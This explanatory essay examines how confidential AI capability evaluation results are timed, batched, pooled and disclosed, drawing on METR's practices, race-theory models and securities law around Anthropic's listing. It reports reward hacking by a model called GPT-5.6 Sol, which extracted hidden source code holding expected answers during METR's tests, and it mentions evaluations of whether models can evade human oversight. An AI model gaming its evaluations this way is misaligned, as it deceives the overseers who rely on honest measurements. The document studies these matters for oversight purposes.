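# When and how to release confidential AI capability results: timing, batching and pooling

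## Confidential capability results and the choices about releasing them

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, and they often let a few outside organisations do some of the testing. The results usually stay private for a while, sometimes for months, because developers do not want rivals to learn what they have built and because some results could help people misuse a model. Meanwhile, governments and everyone else make decisions about AI using evidence about older models. Somebody therefore has to decide when and in what form to release private results.

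Suppose that an evaluator tests an unreleased model in March and finds that it can complete software tasks about twice as long as any public model can. The developer hopes to launch the model in June, but may delay the launch or keep the model for its own use. In April, a government office is drafting rules that assume last autumn's models are the best there are. The evaluator has signed an agreement that forbids it even to confirm that it is testing something. If it could publish now, the office would have better evidence, but every rival would learn three months early that such a jump is possible. If it waits for the launch, the office will finish its draft without the result. The evaluator could also ask to brief the office privately, publish something vaguer, or include the result in a figure that covers several companies, but each of these options has drawbacks too.

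### What the results are and who holds them

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, especially in areas where the ability could cause severe harm, such as hacking or biology. Researchers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. They also run evaluations to find bad behaviour or to check a company's safety procedures, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains all of these plainly. If the results show that a model is very good at hacking, for example, its developer can make it decline hacking requests from the general public.

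Probably the best-known figure of this kind is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on its own. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

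A confidential result is an evaluation result known only to the developer and those it has told, usually under contract. Many such results concern internal models, which a developer has trained but not released, and may already be using itself. Internal use matters because some of the worst risks can arise before release. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it looked mainly at what further development inside the company might produce over the next six months, since a model that greatly speeds up AI research could do so before customers have access to it.

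Outside evaluators, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), test other organisations' models. The public mostly learns about their findings from system cards, which developers publish with their models to report tests and safeguards. A developer can publish a system card without a general launch. Anthropic did so in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to make generally available because the model's capabilities had grown so much. It gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Some developers also publish periodic risk reports, which cover the risks from all their models, including internal ones, and do not depend on any one launch.

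### Why evaluators agree to keep quiet

An evaluator could avoid confidentiality terms by waiting for the launch and testing the commercial product. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the product's guardrails can hide what the model is able to do, and that rate limits can prevent enough test runs for a statistically meaningful result. Most importantly, they add, the evaluator would find a dangerous capability only after the developer had released it.

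So evaluators want early access, and more than the ability to chat with the model. Charnock and colleagues separate three things that a developer can grant, which are access to the model, information about it, and time. Developers have reason to worry about the first two. A skilled evaluator can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words. An evaluator with access to the safety filters learns how to get round them, and one that works with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and believe that technical, legal and physical safeguards can contain the risk. One of the legal safeguards is the non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

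In practice, confidentiality covers much more than weights and code. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality in a post on how it protects confidential information. At the strictest end are a non-public model's capabilities, the evaluation's timetable and the developer's identity, which only the researchers directly involved may know. Staff refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in the conversation know which company it belongs to. METR also warns staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to something, because anyone who hears enough denials can work out the rest by exclusion. It also warns them against betting on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. These precautions guard against leakage, which is anything the developer wanted to keep private that a reader can learn from a disclosure, its timing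 or its absence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power", and no law obliges them to let outside evaluators in. METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator that pushes hard for early publication therefore risks losing its next round of access, though none of this shows that any particular finding is too lenient.

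### From test run to publication

Take the March result and follow it out of the building, using what evaluators have disclosed about real cases.

The developer completely controls the first step. It can refuse access, or choose which version evaluators get and when. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the raw text of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's updated answers to a risk questionnaire. Other evaluators have had less access, and especially less time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the Astra model but got four, and it cut the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10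 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

The evaluator is in charge during the test itself. METR first sets up access and studies how the model behaves, then tries out tools and settings on a small set of practice tasks to maximize its performance. It then launches six independent runs on each task in the main set, around a thousand in all. These should take about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and METR restarts. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated and rescore them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, which is roughly the entire notice period that Kasten describes, so there is little time to deal with unexpected problems.

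GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating runs as failures, METR's usual method, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR published all three estimates and said that it considered none of them a robust measurement. A confidential result is often still an unsettled judgement when the developer first sees it, which is a fair reason for some delay.

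The evaluator then sends the developer a private report. METR sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, according to a comment by METR staff member Lucas Sato listing what METR had removed from the public version, which is dated 7 August. At this stage the developer can change the report's conclusion by supplying information, without editing the text. METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified and assumed to be true. These included assurances that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting the core results. OpenAI also shared confidential information about the assumptions behind METR's six-month forecast, but the public learned only that it had done so.

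The developer then reviews the text. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check for confidential material and leave conclusions about risk alone, and it reports making no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, while METR was free to publish whatever depended only on information that had since become public. The veto is therefore strongest before a launch, when the March evaluator would want to speak, and weakens as more is disclosed. METR cautions against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Evaluators sometimes attach a redaction statement, a published note on whether material was removed and whether the conclusions depended on it.

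Finally, the result appears in the developer's system card, on the evaluator's own site, or both. The developer decides how much to include in the system card. In September 2026, Anthropic summarized METR's testing of Claude Fable 5.1 and METR's contribution to the assessment of automated AI research in one sentence, which said the findings were consistent with Anthropic's own view. METR's list of evaluation reports has no separate entry for that model. METR's rule for its own site is to publish once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind.

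Under that rule, the developer largely controls the date, because it decides when a model becomes public. "Public" seems to have a loose meaning here, since METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, a month after Anthropic had announced the model and declined to release it generally. The evaluator can also keep a result from appearing, if it doubts the result or runs out of staff time. In one update, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. Readers can't tell from such a gap whether METR never ran the test or ran it and distrusted the number.

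### Four choices, and two ways of combining results

At some point on that path, someone decides when each result comes out, who receives it, how much detail it contains, and whether it appears alone or with others.

The release date depends on a trigger, the event that makes a disclosure due, such as a launch, a fixed calendar date or the crossing of a capability threshold. Waiting produces staleness, the gap between a published result and what the best models can do when someone reads it. Under staged disclosure, a restricted group learns the result first, and the public learns it later or in less detail. The amount of detail can range from METR's long report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which includes confidence intervals and a list of ways it could be wrong, to Anthropic's one sentence on Claude Fable 5.1.

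Accepting a limit on one of these choices can make it easier to get agreement on another. Even if the March evaluator could never get permission to publish the exact figure with the developer's name, it might get permission in April to give the figure to one government office, or to tell everybody that some model is well beyond the public ones. Negotiating only the date therefore leaves out most of the possible agreements.

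People can combine results in two different ways, so the choice of whether a result appears alone needs more exact terms. Let *r*(*i*, *t*) be the result of testing developer *i*'s model at time *t*.

Batching keeps *i* fixed and collects results over a range of *t*. For example, Developer A tests models in January, February and March, then publishes all three results under its own name on 31 March. If A leaves out the test dates, a rival learns that A made a jump during the quarter but may not learn in which month. However, batching delays the January result by at least two months.

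Pooling combines results from several developers (several values of *i*), who are called contributors. For example, developers A, B and C each give a March result to an evaluator, who publishes a figure or finding that is not tied to any one of them, such as the highest of the three results. The reader learns that some developer had reached a certain level by March, and the hope is that the reader can't tell which one.

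A table that prints each company's score next to its name is not pooled, and it is batched only if someone held the scores back to release them together. An evaluator can also do both, by gathering results from several developers over a quarter and publishing one combined finding. This gives contributors the protections of both batching and pooling, but it delays the oldest results. METR has tried something similar with its Frontier Risk Report, which METR's *Featured Research* page dates to 19 May 2026 and describes as covering February to March.

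### Outside evaluation since 2023

Almost all of these arrangements are recent. On 17 March 2023, according to METR's *Research* archive, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published an account of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Barnes said the team was looking at whether the models could gain resources autonomously and evade human oversight. The team could not fine-tune GPT-4 and did not test the version that OpenAI deployed, which had improvements relevant to those abilities. The team, now called METR, later insisted that the tests were informal pilots and not audits. Everything was under NDA, and the team had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. It announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and took the name METR that December.

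The next entry in METR's dated list of evaluation reports is GPT-4o, on 7 August 2024, nearly 17 months after the first. Then the pace picks up:

| Year | Reports on METR's list | With the developer's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 3 | 3 |
| 2025 | 9 | 6 |
| 2026, to 22 September | 2 | 2 |

The three reports without company involvement all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR depended on a company's cooperation for the other twelve, though it received no compensation beyond access and free use of the models. The list comes from one organisation and omits a good deal, including many of the models on METR's own time-horizon chart, so the counts are only a rough guide to how outside evaluation grew.

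The drop in 2026 reflects a change in the kind of work more than a retreat. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the GPT-5 evaluation as a big step forward, largely because OpenAI had answered a new "assurance checklist" about whether the measurements could be misleading. That November, METR (2025) wrote that this had inspired it to scale risk assessment across the industry. It had also begun to review developers' own risk documents. METR's *Updates* include reviews of Anthropic's documents in October 2025 and in March, May, October and November 2026. In May 2026, METR (2026), which had seen non-public material, concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low catastrophic risk from automated research and development.

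By the autumn of 2026, the companies were promising more outside scrutiny. Executives of six firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Anthropic also arranged for evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture to work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, based on about 11 weeks of internal data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's main estimate that, on well-specified tasks, the pace was roughly twice that of a year earlier.

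Anthropic redacted a lot of that report. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. An explanation of why a whole company had sped up would be useful to a rival for much longer than a single score showing what one model could do, which was the secret in 2023.

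## What a capability result gives away, and to whom

The March evaluator found that an unreleased model could complete tasks about twice as long as any public model can. A rival developer would want to know how the model got so good. A hacker would want to know what it can break into and whether anyone outside the company can access it. A prospective investor would probably care most about when the model goes on sale. Whether disclosure does harm depends on which of these facts gets out and who can use it.

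### Four kinds of leakage

The most basic information a capability result gives away is that the score is achievable, even if nobody explains how it was reached. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues repeat a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. They worry that a result showing a new offensive capability could attract money to weapons or hacking programmes. An ordinary commercial score is a much less valuable secret, partly because rivals can run their own tests once the model is on sale.

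The method is whatever got the model to that level, such as its training data, its design or the way the company uses AI in its own research. A long evaluation report, unlike a bare score, can reveal a lot of this, because explaining why a model improved partly explains how to reproduce the improvement. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for the redactions of November 2026.

News of outside testing can give away a launch date, because such testing usually happens shortly before a release. Dates inside a report can have the same effect. According to Head Topics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*, METR's November report on Anthropic said when three unreleased models had finished training: one in July, one in August to September and one in September to October. The report called them only Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, but a rival that knows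 how long Anthropic usually takes between training and release could still make a decent guess at its launch calendar. Anthropic had the right to redact the dates and left them in, so it presumably didn't mind much.

Finally, a result can give away hazardous detail, which directly helps someone do harm. Shevlane and colleagues include the test questions, since other people could train a model on them to make it better at the dangerous task. They also list the prompts and training tricks that evaluators use to bring out a hidden ability, and any models that researchers have deliberately trained to be dangerous.

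An evaluator can often publish one kind of information without the others. For example, "This model passed our threshold for hacking" reveals the model's rough level of hacking ability, but nothing about the method and nothing that would help an attacker.

### Rivals, misusers, investors and bettors

Rival developers can use the level, the method and the date. The method is worth the most to them and stays useful for longest.

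Misusers need hazardous detail and, usually, a model to use it on. Knowing that a company has an internal model that is excellent at hacking doesn't help a criminal who can't access the model, although it might encourage a well-funded group to try to steal it. But Shevlane and colleagues expect the tricks for bringing out an ability to work on similar models too, so a developer that never releases its model can still help misusers by publishing exactly how the evaluator got it to misbehave.

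Investors want the level and the date so they can estimate future sales. Bettors on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, often need less information. If a contract pays out when a company launches a model before July, someone who knows only that an evaluator has just started testing the model can profit. The bet then tips off everyone else, because observers will suspect that somebody has inside information if the contract's price jumps from 30 cents to 45 cents with no public news.

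### Would a rival really cut corners?

Most of the case against early disclosure concerns rivals. Shevlane and colleagues think that sharing results before deployment could alert competitors to coming products, who might then rush their own launches and spend less time on safety. They add that dangerous capabilities tend to accompany general capability, so a competitor could also learn from the results that it is falling behind, and sacrifice safety to catch up.

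For this to happen, the rival has to learn something new, change its plans because of it, and become less careful as a result. If each step had a 70% chance of happening, independently of the others, all three would happen about a third of the time.

Paul Christiano, who helped set up the ARC evaluations team that became METR and co-wrote the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, doubts the first two steps. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argues that people who work with language models every day already have a good feel for what the models can do. He thinks published results mostly inform everyone else, and that the people who push progress hardest are the least sensitive to them.

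That seems right for models already on the market, which he was writing about. It works less well for an internal model, because no rival has used it. But a rival has its own internal models and can guess roughly what a competitor's next one will look like. It would learn very little from a result in line with the trend and a lot from one far above it. Unfortunately, results far above the trend are also the ones that governments most need to hear about.

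On the second step, Christiano argues that the companies racing ahead are already short of chips, money and trained researchers, so more excitement speeds them up less and less. He also thinks that faster progress today makes later progress harder, because the easy improvements have already been made. For investment in AI agents, he guesses that speeding progress up by one day now slows it by half a day later, though he is sympathetic to anything from zero to 0.9 days. He thinks a day later, when the systems are powerful, is worth about twice as much as a day now, or more. On those numbers the loss and the gain roughly cancel out, so he is unsure whether such a speedup is bad at all.

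Disclosure could even discourage rivals. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons economists have given for firms to reveal their progress voluntarily, including showing strength and commitment to the race and getting risk-averse competitors to drop out. The largest AI developers seem unlikely to drop out over one score, but a smaller company might well give up on matching it.

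Evaluators who worry about races should perhaps guard a model's launch date more carefully than its capability level. A rival that learns in March that a competitor will launch in June can't do much new research in three months. But it can move its own launch forward, and safety testing is one of the few things it could shorten to do so.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

The third step, from changed plans to less care, is the subject of a formal model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a fixed research capability *x*, drawn at random from a range between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so a state's performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. State 1 wins with probability

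1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead matters. With *m* = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning regardless of who leads. With *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives about a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 about 95%. As *m* grows without limit, the leading state's chance of winning approaches 100%.

The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *η* if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *η* (enmity) is how much a state minds losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases, in which neither state knows any capability (even its own), each state knows only its own, or both capabilities are public.

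Making capabilities public can raise or lower safety, depending on how far apart the states turn out to be. If the gap is large, the leader can be careful because the laggard has little hope of winning. If it is small, both states cut safety to get ahead. In the extreme case where the state that is ahead always wins, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap in capability divided by the enmity, *η*, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.9 lets the leader be completely safe. A gap of 0.09 reduces its safety to 0.1, so its victory has a 90% chance of ending in disaster.

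Which effect is bigger depends mainly on decisiveness. Public information is more dangerous than private information when small leads decide the race, enmity is high and capabilities vary widely. As decisiveness falls, public information becomes safer than private information, with the switch at *m* = 6 in Emery-Xu and colleagues' illustration. A race in which no state knows even its own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each state knows its own. This is an awkward result for people who run capability evaluations, although a developer would struggle to sell a model without knowing how good it is.

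The paper's historical examples also include one race sped up by a revealed capability and one caused by secrecy. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, and President Eisenhower had given the speed of the American programme a low priority. He changed that after the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. Secrecy caused the race in long-range missiles. American officials believed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of missiles built as early as 1959, and they built quickly in response. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since its inventors chose them to fit.

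Applying the model to AI companies takes some care. In the model, "public" means that both sides know both capabilities, whereas a disclosure by one developer informs only its rivals. The model also fixes each side's capability at the start, so nobody can catch up by copying, and it doesn't cover leaks of method. It is also unclear how decisive competition between AI companies is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as most new AI models are. But several AI companies sell similar products at the same time, and the one in second place still earns money. The March result could have either effect, depending on whether it shows rivals a large gap or a small one.

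Two related models also suggest that the gap between leader and laggard matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard stays away from one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both would keep the pact out of self-interest. When the rewards for being first are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap.

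There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a game. Each round, choosing Safe moved a player forward one step and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one in five chance of being the last.

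Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. In a later look at the data, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent did, with odds roughly 1.8 times as high in the fullest version of the analysis. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being further ahead made players more careful in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) but had no significant effect in another (*p* = 0.113).

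This may well not carry over to companies. If it does, seeing a rival take risks does more damage than seeing it pull ahead. A score published with evidence of careful testing might then do less harm than a score published alone, or than a rumour that a competitor has skipped its tests.

### Christiano's estimate, and a compromise

Christiano weighs these harms against the benefits of wider understanding. Developers that underestimate their own models take too few precautions, and governments react to dangerous capabilities mostly when they know about them. He thinks realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent, and his "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times the harm from acceleration. He offers no calculation for this ratio, so it mainly indicates how strongly he holds the view.

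Part of his case now looks weaker. He was especially unworried about speeding up AI agents, because in 2023 it looked as if they could become about as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol has repeatedly extracted the expected answers from hidden code, which suggests otherwise. His argument about understanding still holds and may even be stronger, since outsiders would want to know about that kind of cheating.

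His position is less unusual than he feared. According to *My team at Open Philanthropy just launched two requests for proposals*, a staff member at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked 47 fairly senior people working on catastrophic risks from AI whether funding better capability measurements would do more good than harm. Thirty replied, and 25 of them were positive. But the question was about funding measurements, and a person can favour measuring a model without wanting the result released before launch.

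Shevlane and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a developer would promptly tell other developers about unexpected model behavior, with only a high-level account of the model's training. It would report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a threshold, set high enough that the report reveals little, and would report the rest when it deploys the model. These reports would leave out most of the detail about the model's capability level to protect the developer's training method and release date.

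### What people can learn from silence

A listener can also learn from what people decline to say, and much of METR's confidentiality policy deals with this problem.

METR's warning against denying access covers the simplest case. Suppose outsiders know that METR is testing a model from one of five companies. If a researcher truthfully denies working with four of them, outsiders can infer that it is the fifth. Declining to comment can also reveal information. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that METR is testing a certain model, and knows that a researcher with nothing to hide says so three times out of four. If the researcher declines to comment, the chance rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 50%. It stays at 20% only if METR staff always decline, even when they have nothing to hide.

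METR has six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. Staff prefix chat channels and documents with the level so that nobody has to remember it. Developers have codenames too, so staff talk about "the playful-panda lab". Only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model writes, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code. New staff practise on live mock questions. The policy also covers leaks that have nothing to do with AI, such as through thin walls or meeting names displayed outside a conference room.

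METR's rules on commenting about companies show that even a general remark can reveal a capability level. A METR employee may say that one lab's model scored higher than another's if public information supports it. But the policy asks staff not to claim, except in official METR statements, that every lab is still far from managing some task. Someone who has tested the unreleased models would be summarizing the results, rather than just giving an opinion as most people would. METR's warning about prediction markets has the same purpose.

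Economists make a stronger claim, that silence can't protect anyone for long. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) traces this "unraveling" argument to a 1981 paper by Milgrom. Suppose four developers have private results of 10, 8, 6 and 4 hours, and investors know each has one. If they all keep quiet, investors assume the average of 7 hours for each, so the developer with 10 hours gains by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 6, so the developer with 8 hours publishes too. That leaves an average of 5, and the developer with 6 hours follows. The last developer can stay silent, but by then everyone knows it has the worst result.

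For this to work, the audience must know that a result exists and be able to check it, publishing must have no drawbacks, and everyone must agree on which results are good. None of these conditions holds very well for AI evaluations. Outsiders often don't know whether a test took place, and the evaluator who could tell them has signed an NDA. The 11-hour and 270-hour figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show how hard it can be to check a score even with all the data.

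Publishing also harms a developer, because rivals read the result. Suppose this harm is as bad for each developer as a 2-hour drop in its reputation. The developer with 10 hours still publishes, since it gains 3 hours over the assumed average. The developer with 8 hours would gain only 2 over the new average of 6, which doesn't outweigh the harm, so it stays silent and the unravelling stops after one step. The developers that stay silent then have results ranging from 4 to 8 hours.

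The remaining condition fails for an AI developer because its audiences want opposite things, whereas the blog post is about companies that don't know what their audience wants. A very high score on hacking tests may please investors and alarm a regulator, while a low score may do the reverse. When a developer says nothing, a reader can't tell which audience it is trying not to upset.

A developer's silence about an AI capability is usually weak evidence of anything, but it becomes stronger evidence once the developer has a habit of publishing such results. If a company has published biology results with each of its last five models and leaves them out for the sixth, readers can reasonably assume that the results exist and that someone decided not to publish them.

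### When the developer is about to sell shares

Investors were a fairly minor audience while the leading AI companies were private. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 changed that, and METR's report on the company came out during the listing process. Anthropic's June notice of its first filing disclosed little except that the company might go public. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) gives the dates of the public filings, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the pricing dates.

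| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially submits a draft registration statement (form S-1) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Mid-August to late October | METR studies Anthropic's internal data |
| 26 October | Anthropic files the S-1 publicly |
| 2 November | An amended version adds third-quarter results |
| 5 November | METR publishes its report, with Anthropic's redactions |
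| 10 November | Anthropic sets a price range of $70 to $78 a share |
| 18 November | The shares price at $83, and trading starts the next day |

For about 11 weeks, METR, a nonprofit, held unpublished facts about Anthropic while the company was preparing what turned out to be the largest share offering on record. These facts could easily have affected the share price. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and whether that was wise depends on how good its next models are. METR had been measuring Anthropic's progress towards having AI build better AI. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this is the core of the business plan in the filing, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage it.

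US securities law requires a company to include certain information in a registration statement, but not everything investors would like to know. It also lets investors sue over material statements that are false or that mislead by leaving something out. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. No rule specifies whether an evaluation score is material, so the company's lawyers have to decide case by case. The SEC can ask for more information while it reviews a filing. Strauss and O'Reilly wanted it to ask about Anthropic's financial dealings with cloud providers, not its test results.

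The S-1 instead contains general warnings. Its risk factors run to about 94 pages, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, and include a warning that the company's models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Commentary in The State of AI points out that a company makes such statements under legal liability, which gives them more weight than a blog post about the same danger. But because the warnings cover all of the company's models, readers learn almost nothing from them about any particular one.

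Anyone who trades on material non-public information in breach of a duty of confidence commits insider trading. Signing an NDA is one way to take on that duty, so the rule applies to evaluators as well as employees. Once a company is listed, Regulation FD also bars it from privately giving material information to market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, unless it also tells the public. Disclosures to recipients who agree to keep the information confidential are exempt, so outside evaluations can continue under NDA, but the company can't casually hint at a result to a friendly investor.

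A listing also changes a company's incentives, though the direction is not obvious. Scripps News reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", even though a company selling shares would seem to want its progress to look fast. The public report put the speedup of research from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2", as quoted by Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a true figure above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If Anthropic lowered the number with investors in mind, it made itself look less attractive to those who would welcome faster progress. It may have wanted to sound like a normal company, which is how Mowshowitz reads the S-1, or it may have been cautious. Nothing in the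 reporting shows that the share sale influenced the wording, or that METR's findings moved the share price.

The economists' conditions fit ordinary financial results much better than they fit evaluation scores. Anthropic's third-quarter results appeared only in the amended S-1, a week after the original filing. They showed revenue up 47% on the previous quarter, but also an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million. Anthropic couldn't have withheld them for long, because everybody knew that the quarter had ended and that there would be figures for it. Investors have no similar schedule from which to know when evaluation results exist.

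Shareholders may try to infer capability results from launch dates. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. When a model is late, shareholders will have to guess whether it is too dangerous or just not good enough. Employees who have seen the test results will know which, and non-founder staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading.

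## What delay costs

While an evaluator or developer keeps a result private, other people keep training better models, so the result becomes less useful. This loss is fairly easy to estimate when a capability grows at a steady rate. But a one-week delay can do more damage than a six-month delay if somebody needed the result for a decision that week.

### How quickly a result goes stale

A simple formula gives the staleness of a result, meaning how far it lags behind the best current models. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every *T* months. If an evaluator tests the best model in existence and publishes the result *d* months later, the published figure is too low by a factor of

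2^(*d*/*T*).

If time horizons double every four months, then by the time a 12-hour horizon measured in March is published in June, the best model can already manage about 20 hours. The delay runs from the date of the test or, for documents like Anthropic's risk reports, from the last day they cover.

| Doubling time | 1 month late | 3 months late | 6 months late | 12 months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
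| 89 days | 1.27 | 2.04 | 4.15 | 17 |
| 4 months | 1.19 | 1.68 | 2.83 | 8 |
| 196 days | 1.11 | 1.38 | 1.91 | 3.6 |

The top and bottom rows use estimates that METR (2026) published in January of how long its 50% time horizon takes to double. The estimates were 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Four months is close to the middle estimate and is also the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article.

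ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis behind these doubling times to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% error either way would put the factor for a six-month delay between about 2.6 and 3.2.

The formula also fits an older case. The first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025, and its leaders decided they couldn't wait a year to update it. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, cites a study in which the best time horizon rose from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. With a four-month doubling time, 40 minutes would grow to about 135 minutes in those seven months.

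The choice of measure matters more than the exact doubling time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. That rate can double only once more, because it can't exceed 100%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of real tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI is growing far more slowly than METR's chart suggests. If he is right, an old result about real work is less misleading than an equally old result from METR's task suite. Some abilities may barely be improving. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

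Even on METR's time-horizon measure, increases by the same factor don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

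### Claude Mythos Preview

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to the public chart on 8 May. By then the result was 38 to 68 days old, depending on the day it was tested. With a four-month doubling time, the formula gives growth by a factor of 1.24 to 1.47 over that delay. But it assumes that the test can still measure the best models and that progress is smooth, and neither was really true here.

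METR had warned in January that its test had few tasks left that the latest models couldn't complete. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. On the day it added Mythos Preview, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Publishing the number in March would have shown sooner that the model was near the top of the scale, but not how far past the top the model could go.

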